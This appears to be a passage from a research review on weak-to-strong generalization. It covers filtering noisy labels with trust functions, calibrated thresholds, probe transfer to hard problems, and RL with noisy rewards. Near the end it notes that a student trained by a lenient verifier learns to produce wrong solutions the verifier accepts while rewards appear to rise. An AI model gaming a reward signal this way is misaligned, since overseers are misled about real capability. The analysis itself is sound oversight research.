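Uzunoğlu and colleagues published the difficulty of the labels they kept from Omni-MATH. These figures are for the 1.7B labeler, and an answer counts as right if either an answer-matching program or a judge model accepted it.

| Difficulty level | Problems in the pool | Labels kept | Share of kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 335 | 239 | 80% |
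| 2 | 343 | 106 | 67% |
| 3 | 224 | 20 | 65% |
| 4 | 957 | 37 | 19% |
| 5 | 890 | 14 | 21% |

Levels 4 and 5 contain two thirds of the problems but only 51 (12%) of the kept labels, and about 41 of those are wrong. With the two larger labelers, about 44% of the kept labels at these levels were right. The overall purity of 69% is therefore a poor guide to label accuracy on the hard problems. Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't report the labelers' accuracy at each level before filtering, so it isn't clear how much the filter raised accuracy on the hard problems, if at all.

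A trust function can achieve a good AUC just by recognising easy problems. Suppose half of a pool is easy, with 60% of its labels right, and half is hard, with 10% right. A score that is high for every easy problem and low for every hard one has an AUC of 0.77, even though it can't distinguish right from wrong labels within either half.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chance that a particular answer is right from the share of right answers a model would give over many attempts at the same question, which measures difficulty. To separate the two, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same question. On new questions from the two hardest levels of a proof task, a probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%). The scores clearly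 reflected more than difficulty, but a simple classifier that read only the words of the answer did equally well (75%). The right answer usually came later in the text than the wrong one, so the probe may have learned a timing cue.

Trust functions for chess also use more than the question. Their AUC was 0.74 with the hidden state from the last token of the puzzle, before the labeler had answered, and 0.96 with the hidden state from the end of the answer.

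Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran a control experiment with chess puzzles to test how much of the students' improvement came from easier examples. They chose weak labels at random but with the same mix of puzzle ratings as the trusted labels. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles each student solved.

| Student | Random labels | Random labels, same difficulty as the trusted ones | Trusted labels |
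|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 |

Easier puzzles account for most of the smallest student's gain and about a third of the 4B student's. For the two largest students, matching the difficulty made random labels slightly worse, so the benefit of trusted labels must have come from something else. Cleaner labels may be one cause, but the choice of puzzles also matters. The 14B student solved 43.6% of test puzzles after training on gold labels for the puzzles the filter chose, compared with 39.9% after training on the same number of gold-labeled puzzles chosen without the filter. This control doesn't test transfer to harder examples, since the trust function came from the same kind of puzzle.

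### Why noisy labels were enough, and what they leave out

Several things may explain how students learned so much from labels that were wrong nearly a third of the time. Most of the kept problems were easy and had mostly right labels, and training on easy problems often improves performance on moderately harder ones. Some wrong labels may also have been harmless. If the labeler's answer to a hard problem is wrong and none of the student's attempts match it, GRPO has no attempt to reinforce. A wrong label does harm when the student sometimes makes the same mistake. Uzunoğlu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

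A label that the dataset marks as wrong can still be good. In chess, many of the trusted moves marked as mistakes were at least as strong as the official solution, according to the chess program Stockfish, and 66% of them led to a forced win. Replacing the trusted moves with the official ones made the students slightly worse.

These results don't show that the students learned from the hard problems. With the 1.7B labeler, the kept set contained only about ten correct labels for the 1,847 problems at levels 4 and 5. If those problems require a technique that easier ones don't, a student would have almost no correct examples of it. The trusted labels can bring out abilities the student already has, and the AIME results suggest that this helps a lot. But the trusted labels can't replace gold labels for methods that appear only in hard problems.

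The selection may also favor some types of hard problems over others. If a labeler usually solves hard algebra problems but fails at hard geometry, an accurate trust function will discard most of the geometry labels. The student's training set will have fewer wrong labels but hardly any geometry. A team could check for this without gold labels by counting how many labels the trust function keeps for each type of problem.

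### Setting a threshold needs hard gold labels

In practice, a team has to decide how many labels to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe a rule for this, which uses a set of gold examples from the target data to find the lowest trust score that keeps the share of wrong labels below a limit. For each candidate threshold θ, let r be the share of wrong labels among the n gold examples that score at least θ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true share of wrong labels above that threshold is at most

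U(θ) = r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The team picks the lowest threshold with U(θ) below its limit.

In a chess test with 3,000 gold examples, a limit of 10% and δ = 0.1, the rule set a threshold of 0.895 and kept about 16% of the labels. With roughly 474 gold examples above the threshold, the added term is 0.049, so the rule allows at most 5% of those examples to have wrong labels. On separate puzzles, the share of wrong labels stayed below 10%.

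The guarantee covers only a threshold chosen in advance. A team that tries 3,000 thresholds may find one that passes by luck. The team can correct for this by replacing δ with δ/3,000, but then the lowest bound at any threshold is 15%, so none passes. Trying only 100 thresholds shrinks the added term, but it is still 0.085 with 474 examples. The team can instead choose the threshold on one half of the gold examples and check it on the other.

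The bound applies only to data like the gold examples, so easy gold examples give no guarantee for hard labels. Even if every kept label is correct, the bound falls below 10% only with at least 116 kept gold examples. A filter that keeps 16% of hard labels would therefore need about 725 hard gold examples to get below 10%.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, show what can happen when a team uses easy examples anyway. They used a similar rule to decide which science questions a language model should answer, based on its confidence, with a limit of 10% wrong answers. When they set the threshold for Qwen3-4B on easy questions and applied it to hard ones, 23.3% of the accepted answers were wrong. (A second model's scores determined which questions were hard.)

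Smaller differences in difficulty also led to violations of the limit. Qwen3-4B exceeded it in 31% of trials when the threshold was set on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions but half the test questions were hard. Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced this to 2%, but requires gold labels at every level. In a test on questions from a new dataset, 25 gold labels from that dataset were too few for the rule to accept any answers. With 50, it accepted 28% of a Llama model's answers, and with 500 it accepted 70%.

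### Other tests of probes on harder questions

Early evidence for transfer came from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which used models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. Probes fitted only on Alice's easy examples did slightly worse on hard examples than probes fitted on all of them. The probes fitted on easy examples could also recover much of the truth on hard examples in Bob's contexts, where the model's own answers were wrong. This is close to what a trust function has to do, although the model's errors came from deliberate training rather than a lack of ability.

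Results from later studies are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B, probes fitted on simple factual statements also worked on MMLU and trivia questions. But *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes fitted on simple facts did poorly on harder factual tasks, including some that involve counting items in a list, with every prompt tested. On one of these tasks, a probe fitted on the task itself had an AUC of about 1, so the model's hidden states contained the right information, but the probe fitted on simple facts didn't detect it.

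Probes can also be less accurate on hard questions when no easy-to-hard transfer is involved. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that after 32 tokens of reasoning, a probe had an AUC of 0.84 on easy questions and 0.76 on hard ones. Part of the drop on harder questions may therefore be unavoidable with this kind of probe, even given more hard gold labels.

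A change of task often harms trust scores more than a change in difficulty does. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess trust function had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than chance, and they conclude that trust depends partly on the form of the task. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), probes that predicted success from the question alone transferred from trivia to other knowledge questions, but neither they nor the alternatives could predict success on GSM8K. Many hard examples differ from easy ones in form as well. For example, a team's easy gold labels might all be for whole-number answers, while its hard examples are proofs.

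### Filters that use the student's knowledge, confidence or agreement

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) instead train a classifier on gold-labelled data to predict, from a question, whether the strong student will answer it correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar examples.

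The method used a 1.8-billion-parameter labeler, a 14-billion-parameter student and a classifier fitted on ARC. Compared with ordinary training on the weak labels, it raised PGR from 45% to 71% on SciQ, from 18% to 41% on BoolQ (reading comprehension) and from 21% to 45% on CosmosQA (commonsense reading). Without the classifier, PGR was 63% on SciQ, 31% on BoolQ and 21% on CosmosQA, so the classifier accounts for the whole gain on CosmosQA.

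The classifier transferred less well to datasets that were harder for the student. On SciQ its AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.92 for a classifier fitted on SciQ itself. The corresponding figures were 0.64 and 0.73 on Winogrande, a harder commonsense test, and 0.48 and 0.69 on GSM8K. An AUC of 0.48 is no better than chance, though Lang and colleagues describe the results as a degree of generalization across tasks and difficulties. GSM8K also differs from ARC in subject and form, so difficulty may not be the main cause of the poor transfer. Even with a perfect classifier, the method would fall back on weak labels for questions the student can't answer, and the weak labeler often does worst on those questions too.

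The simplest filters use the labeler's own confidence and need no gold labels to fit. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested two of them on Omni-MATH. Keeping the answers to which the labeler gave the highest average probability per token beat the random baseline in two of the four pairings and did worse in the other two. Keeping the answers for which the labeler stated the most confidence did worse than random in all four. They also tested a much larger model, a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained to score math solutions, in two pairings. It did slightly better than the trust function in one and slightly worse in the other.

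On the hardest questions, a model's confidence can fail to predict which of its answers are correct. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, one model's confidence predicted correctness with AUCs of 0.89 and 0.78 on two medical datasets where the model answered most questions correctly. On the much harder MedXpertQA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 41% of questions correctly, and its confidence had an AUC of 0.41, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Qwen3.7-Plus answered 57.5% correctly, and its confidence had an AUC of only 0.61. Keeping DeepSeek-V4-Pro's most confident answers would therefore tend to leave a larger share of wrong answers than choosing at random.

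Agreement between labelers is another possible signal. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) used it in *DC-W2S* to select labels for individual steps of biological reasoning, without any gold labels for the steps. They measured how much several labelers agreed on a step and how much they agreed on its 20 most similar steps, then sorted steps into four groups by whether each kind of agreement was high or low. They chose reasoning chains so that each group supplied about a quarter of the steps, because keeping only the steps with high agreement would have favored easy examples, on which labelers agree trivially. A team using trust scores could similarly keep the most trusted labels within each difficulty level. With the 1.7B labeler's answers, however, this would add mostly wrong labels, because even its most trusted answers at levels 4 and 5 were right only about a fifth of the time.

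## What a strong model learns from uncorrected errors on hard examples

Any correction fitted on easy gold labels will probably leave some wrong labels on hard examples, and the strong student then trains on them. The student may learn to repeat the labeler's mistakes or to answer correctly despite them. The labeler's error rates don't determine which happens.

Suppose two verifiers each judge 70% of hard solutions correctly. One errs at random. The other mislabels every geometry solution and nothing else, and geometry makes up 30% of both the correct and the incorrect solutions. Both verifiers have a TPR and a TNR of 0.70, so they have the same transition matrix. The random verifier usually accepts correct solutions and rejects incorrect ones, so a capable student trained on enough of its labels learns to judge every solution correctly. A student trained on the geometry verifier's labels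 learns to misjudge geometry solutions and is right 70% of the time. If training on gold labels would bring the student to 100%, its PGR is 1 with the random verifier and 0 with the geometry verifier.

### How far students improve on their labelers

Most later work builds on experiments by Burns and colleagues, who fine-tuned a small model on gold labels for part of a dataset, used it to label another part, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. All the models were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute varied by seven orders of magnitude.

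| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Above 20% even with very weak labelers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest labelers, sometimes above 40% when labeler and student are close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

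Students nearly always did better than their labelers, but this is easy for a student that already knows the task. In chess, some students with much weaker labelers ended up less accurate than the same model without fine-tuning. These PGRs are also measured over whole test sets, so they don't rule out that a student recovered most of the gap on moderately hard questions and none on the hardest.

Burns and colleagues measured imitation by how often the student and the labeler gave the same answer on test examples. A perfect student would agree with the labeler exactly as often as the labeler is right. With plain training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the labeler's accuracy, so the students must have been repeating some of its mistakes. For yes-or-no labels, the share of examples that both get wrong is

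(agreement + 1 − labeler accuracy − student accuracy) / 2

Suppose the labeler is right on 70% of examples, the student is right on 80%, and they agree on 80%. Then both are wrong on 15%, so the student repeats half of the labeler's mistakes and makes new ones on another 5% of examples.

Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models find it hard to fit the errors of smaller supervisors, at least with limited data. They warn that this may not hold for human labelers, because future models will probably have learned a lot about how people behave, including the mistakes they make.

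### Random errors and errors a student can learn

Burns and colleagues ran a controlled test on science questions to separate the type of error from its frequency. They trained simple classifiers as labelers, each using only the first part of a list of numerical features that a language model computes for each question. A student that uses the whole list can reproduce any of these labelers exactly. Students trained on the labelers' labels were barely more accurate than the labelers. When the researchers instead flipped gold labels at random, at the same error rate, students became much more accurate than the labels they were trained on.

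The student also trained on labels from a 300-feature classifier, with random errors added. Its accuracy came close to the classifier's accuracy without those errors, so it had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. A pool of weak labels on hard examples is likely to contain both kinds, and only the effect of the random errors will shrink as the pool grows.

Tests on the language tasks gave similar results. Burns and colleagues flipped the same number of labels in several ways, such as on random questions or on the longest ones, and PGR varied widely. When the errors were on the longest questions, students learned them much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. In the most extreme test, they added the labeler's answer to the text of every question, so that a student could copy it without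 knowing anything about the subject. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

Length is often a visible sign of difficulty. If a verifier rejects most long proofs, a student can fit the verifier's labels by learning to reject long proofs, which is far easier than learning which ones are valid.

### Mistakes that are costly to fit

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can correct even systematic errors. They point out that a weak model always gives the same example the same label, so its chance of error on any one example is either 0 or 1, and a transition matrix gives only the average across examples.

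Their theory depends on which examples are neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same text. If a student gives neighbors the same answer, then matching a wrong label means also giving the wrong answer to any correctly labeled neighbors, which raises its training loss. If most mislabeled examples have correctly labeled neighbors, the student can fit the labels better overall by answering the mislabeled examples correctly.

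Let α be the labeler's error rate within a class, and let d be the share of labels in that class that the student disagrees with after training. A number c measures how well connected the right and wrong labels are. Any large enough group containing a share u of the correctly labeled examples must have neighbors among more than a share c × u of the mislabeled ones. (The theorem needs this only for groups that the student's own answers could produce.) If the student gives consistent answers to neighbors, then under some further conditions

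student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2)

With α = 0.20, d = 0.20 and c = 0.9, the student's error is at most 13%, below the labeler's 20%. With c = 0.4, the bound is 28%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, with a crude rule as the labeler. The rule calls a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and otherwise gives no label. The student was a simple classifier using a pretrained model's representation of the text. Its errors in the table are the worst of five runs.

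| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler's error | 11% | 33% |
| Measured c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Upper bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the labeler's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, where the labeler was wrong three times as often. The bound correctly predicted which class would improve, but this was a single small test. The outcome also depends on the student, because a model that only counts words could fit the labeler's rule perfectly by looking for "incredible" and "horrible", and would then repeat every mistake.

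The student also did much better than guessing on reviews that had no label, misclassifying 16% of negative reviews and 29% of positive ones. This is encouraging for teams that discard doubtful labels, for example by trust filtering. However, these reviews had no label because they lacked two particular words, not because they were hard to judge.

The theorem requires the labeler to be right more than half the time within each group it covers. Some verifiers fail this condition on hard examples. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, one verifier accepted 83% of a strong model's wrong math solutions. If most solutions in a group of similar ones are mislabeled, a student that treats them alike will tend to spread the error to the rest instead of correcting it.

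### How long training runs

Students often learn the right pattern first and the labeler's mistakes later. In the chatbot preference task, when the student was much larger than the labeler, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the first pass through the training data ended. Burns and colleagues estimate that stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 5 percentage points to PGR on this task and 15 on the language tasks. Finding the peak requires gold labels. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gave only about a third of the improvement.

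Easy gold labels might not help much either. They would show when accuracy on easy examples stops improving, but by then the student could already have learned many of the wrong labels on hard ones.

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyze a simple mathematical model in which the labeler makes errors only on hard examples. Each example contains two clues to its label, plus noise. Some examples have two easy clues, some have two hard ones, and some have one of each. In a picture of a dog, the face might be an easy clue and the tail a hard one. The labeler is too simple to use hard clues, so it guesses on examples with only hard clues. It still labels the mixed examples correctly because of their easy clue, and the student can learn the hard clues from those examples.

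In a simulation, 40% of examples had only easy clues, 30% had only hard clues and 30% had both. The labeler was right 85% of the time. With 75 training examples, the student memorized the labels and did about as well as the labeler. With 2,000, it also fitted the wrong labels but ended up more accurate than the labeler on new examples. With 20,000, it was almost perfect early in training, when it still disagreed with the wrong labels. It became less accurate as it started to fit them.

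Oh and colleagues proved that the early success occurs when data is plentiful, but they observed the later decline without proving it. They explain it by arguing that each example pulls on the student in proportion to how badly the student fits its label. Once the student gives 99% probability to the true answer, a correctly labeled example pulls with strength 0.01 and a mislabeled one with strength 0.99, so one wrong label counts as much as 99 right ones.

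A test on altered images of handwritten digits, some dimmed to make them hard to see, fits this account only loosely. The student was 1.4 points less accurate than the labeler with 500 training images, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. Results varied by one to four points between runs, so the drop from 2.4 to 0.7 points could be chance.

The model's assumption that guesses on hard examples are right half the time is also optimistic. In the simulation, 75% of the examples with at least one hard clue therefore have the right label. If the labeler were wrong on every example with only hard clues, that figure would drop to 50%, and the mixed examples would no longer outweigh the mistakes. Oh and colleagues' proofs also require mixed examples to be much more common than examples with only hard clues. A pool of routine arithmetic and olympiad proofs,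 with little in between, might not contain enough mixed examples.

### Whether the student already knows the answer

A student that already knows the answer can be trained to trust itself. Burns and colleagues did this with a confidence loss, which replaces the weak label with a blend:

training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight on that answer, α, rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose a verifier gives a solution a 20% chance of being correct and a large student gives it 90%. The target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, so training lowers the student's estimate only slightly, and the student still rates the solution as probably correct.

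On the language tasks, with the smallest labeler and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made students repeat fewer of the labeler's mistakes. It slightly reduced accuracy for smaller students, presumably because they had less knowledge to draw on. Even large students benefited little when the question included the labeler's answer, with an average PGR of only 5%.

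The confidence loss preserves the student's mistakes as much as its correct answers. If the student gives a correct solution a 10% chance of being right and the verifier gives it 80%, the target is 20%, so the student's estimate barely changes. The loss therefore helps only where the student is right more often than the labeler when they disagree. Large students may well meet this condition on hard examples, but their accuracy is also lower there, and easy gold labels can't confirm that they meet it.

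The method also requires a rough estimate of the share of examples in each class. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets and set the rounding threshold so that half of the predictions in each batch became 1. For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the class shares from the weak labels, but those estimates can be wrong on hard examples. In Case B above, the verifier accepts 47.5% of hard solutions when only 30% are correct, so a threshold based on its labels would round too many of the student's predictions up to "correct".

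### Noisy hard labels or cleaner easy ones

If a student model is likely to learn the errors in the labels of hard examples, a team might do better to leave those examples out. Hase and colleagues tested this choice by training a simple classifier on 160 MMLU questions, either all high-school or all college level, and evaluating it on college questions. They mislabeled college questions at twice the rate of high-school questions.

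Once about 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong, training on the high-school questions gave better results on the college test than training on the college questions. Hase and colleagues consider it plausible that the error rate doubles on harder questions, because human experts answer about 90% of MMLU questions correctly but at most 72% of the questions in GPQA, a harder graduate-level science test. They also found that if a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, spending the same budget on easy labels worked better more often than not.

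A team that measured noise only on easy examples would miss the doubling on hard ones. Suppose it correctly measures a 10% error rate on easy examples and assumes that hard examples have the same rate. Hard examples would then look like the better choice, because in this experiment they did no worse than easy ones even when 10% of hard labels and only 5% of easy labels were wrong. But if the error rate on hard examples is actually 20%, easy examples are better, and the team would choose the wrong training data.

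The mistake also affects how much data the team thinks it has. With two possible labels and random errors at a rate e, a noisy label is worth very roughly (1 − 2e)² of a clean one. 10,000 hard labels are therefore worth about 6,400 clean ones at an error rate of 10%, but only about 3,600 at 20%.

The threshold between 10% and 20% comes from one dataset and one training method, so it isn't a general rule. A classifier trained on only 160 examples can do little to average out random errors, and a much larger set of noisy hard labels might beat easy ones. If the errors on hard examples are systematic, more data won't average them out, and easy examples could be the better choice at lower error rates.

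### When the labeler faces unfamiliar data

In most of these experiments, the labelers had trained on the same kind of data that they labeled. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, studied labelers trained on a different kind of data. The labeler was AlexNet, an old image classifier, trained on ordinary photos. The student was a simple classifier using features from DINO, a much stronger vision model. When the pool consisted of photos with added blur, noise or other corruption, the student was less accurate than its labeler for 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

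Copying alone can't explain why the student is less accurate than the labeler, because a perfect copy would be equally accurate. The student must have replaced right labels with wrong ones more often than the reverse. This probably happened because wrong labels outnumbered right ones among similar images, and the student learned the majority label.

Jeon and colleagues propose RAVEN, which trains the student on labels from several labelers at once. It starts with the examples on which all the labelers agree, and gives every labeler an equal weight. It then uses the whole pool and alternately updates the student and the weights to bring the student's predictions and the combined labels closer together. The table shows percent accuracy. In its first three rows, the pool comes from different camera locations, hospitals or years than the labelers' training data.

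| Pool | One labeler | Student, one labeler | Student, three labelers with equal weights | Student, RAVEN with three labelers | Student, gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos | 43.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue scans | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images | 26.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| Ordinary photos, no shift | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

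RAVEN usually gave the highest weight to the labeler that was most accurate on the new data, without using any gold labels, but it closed only a small part of the gap to gold labels in the three shifted pools. Plain training doesn't always fail. In five text classification tests with a similar shift, students always did at least slightly better than their labelers.

RAVEN may be less effective when the shift is from easy to hard examples. It gives each labeler a single weight for the whole pool, even if that labeler is much better on easy problems than on hard ones. Jeon and colleagues tried separate weights for each example, but these gave worse results. RAVEN also starts with unanimous labels, which assumes that agreement indicates accuracy, but language models often make the same mistakes. The labelers in the main experiments differed only in their random starting points, so they may share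 more mistakes than labelers of different kinds would.

The link between an example and its weak label can also change from one setting to another, which Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call supervision drift in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*. They studied experiments that use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to suppress genes in human cells. No one had directly measured how well the suppression worked, so they used the change in gene activity between day 2 and day 7 as a weak label. A model trained on gene activity at day 2 ranked new day-2 data moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.44 with the weak labels) and did nearly as well when trained on a different cell line (0.40). On day-7 data, its correlation was 0.01.

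This is weaker evidence about label errors than it may appear, because without true labels, Shoeibi and colleagues can show that the relation between gene activity and the weak label changed, but not that the weak label became less accurate. They also calculate the weak label by subtracting the day-2 response, which may by itself create a correlation with day-2 data. When they recalculated the labels from separate genetic data, the model also did poorly across cell lines (−0.21), so the contrast between the two kinds of shift mostly disappeared.

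A proposed warning sign is a change in how strongly each feature correlates with the weak label, which can be measured without gold labels. A team could check whether the features that predict a verifier's acceptance of solutions to easy problems also predict its acceptance of solutions to hard ones. A large change would be a reason for caution, but it could mean either that the verifier makes different errors on hard problems or that correct solutions to them look different.

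### Why accuracy doesn't determine a labeler's value

A team with several labelers might try to avoid these problems by choosing the one that is most accurate on hard examples. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that even this can be the wrong choice. They consider students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, such as a linear model on top of fixed features, and measure error by the average squared difference from the truth. In the main case, such a student divides a labeler's error into a part that it can represent and a part that it can't. It learns the first and filters out the rest:

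student's error = its error with clean labels + the part of the labeler's error that it can represent

In one example, the labelers' average error is 5 in two scenarios, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures would arise if the labelers' error had parts of size 4 and 1, and the student's error with clean labels were 2. The student's error would then be 2 + 1 = 3 if it could represent only the small part, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it could represent only the large part.

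Unlabeled data isn't always enough to tell which labeler is better. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same examples, the same two labelers and therefore the same trained students, but different true answers. In one world, a student trained on the first labeler's labels has an error of 4.25, which is worse than the labeler's 3.25. In the other, the student's error is 8.25, which is better than the labeler's 11.25. The best weights for combining the two labelers are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other.

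A few gold labels can settle the question. The number needed depends mainly on how many labelers there are and how their students differ, not on how many features the student uses. But Li and Cai assume the gold examples come from the same distribution as the pool, so this result doesn't cover an easy gold subset.

The theorem shows only that a labeler's accuracy can be a misleading guide to its student's accuracy. In Jeon and colleagues' image experiments, more accurate labelers generally produced more accurate students. The theory also does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model, where the features change during training.

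### Reinforcement learning with wrong rewards

Weak labels can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on up to 2,048 problems. For some of the problems, they replaced the correct answer with the wrong answer that the model itself gave most often. This makes the test demanding, because the model was already likely to produce these wrong answers.

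Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of the answers wrong as they did with clean answers. Qwen models still improved on math and science when 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama models did clearly worse on those subjects once half the answers were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models learned before reinforcement learning. Trained on eight problems with correct answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in math gained 30 percentage points on MATH-500 before its training reward levelled off, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 11. The Llama model also earned rewards for wrong answers almost as quickly as for right ones, which suggests it was memorizing them. Its reasoning often failed to support its final answer, even when the answer was right.

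To test this explanation, they gave the base Llama model further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. With both steps, the model improved substantially even when 70% of the answers were wrong. Fine-tuning alone was not enough at that noise level.

These results may be too optimistic for hard examples. Rahman and colleagues chose at random which problems would have wrong answers, and left out any problem that the model never solved in 16 attempts. Real errors tend to concentrate on hard problems. If 5% of the answers are wrong on the easier three quarters of a pool and 65% on the hardest quarter, the overall error rate is 20%, which seems safe by their results. But on the hardest quarter, most of the rewarded answers would be wrong.

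*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports less favorable results. Performance fell steadily, by up to 11.4%, as the share of wrong answers rose. A model trained entirely on wrong answers roughly matched the untrained model on MATH-500 when each had one attempt per problem. On the harder AIME problems, it did worse than the untrained model for almost every number of attempts. Rewarding the model only for using the right answer format worked better than rewarding wrong answers.

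Noise corrections are harder to apply when answers are open-ended. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a transition matrix needs a fixed list of possible labels, while a math problem has unlimited possible wrong answers. A verifier that only accepts or rejects each solution avoids this problem, because its true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) describe its average errors. Correct solutions are rewarded at a rate of TPR and incorrect ones at a rate of 1 − TNR, so training favors correct solutions on average as long as TPR + TNR is above 1.

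In Case B, the verifier rewards 65% of correct hard solutions and 40% of incorrect ones, so training still favors correct solutions. A verifier with the lowest TPR and lowest TNR mentioned earlier, which come from separate comparisons by Zhou and colleagues, would reward 51% of correct solutions and 83% of incorrect ones. The student would then learn to write the kind of wrong solution that the verifier accepts, and a team that had measured the verifier only on easy problems would see the student's rewards rise.
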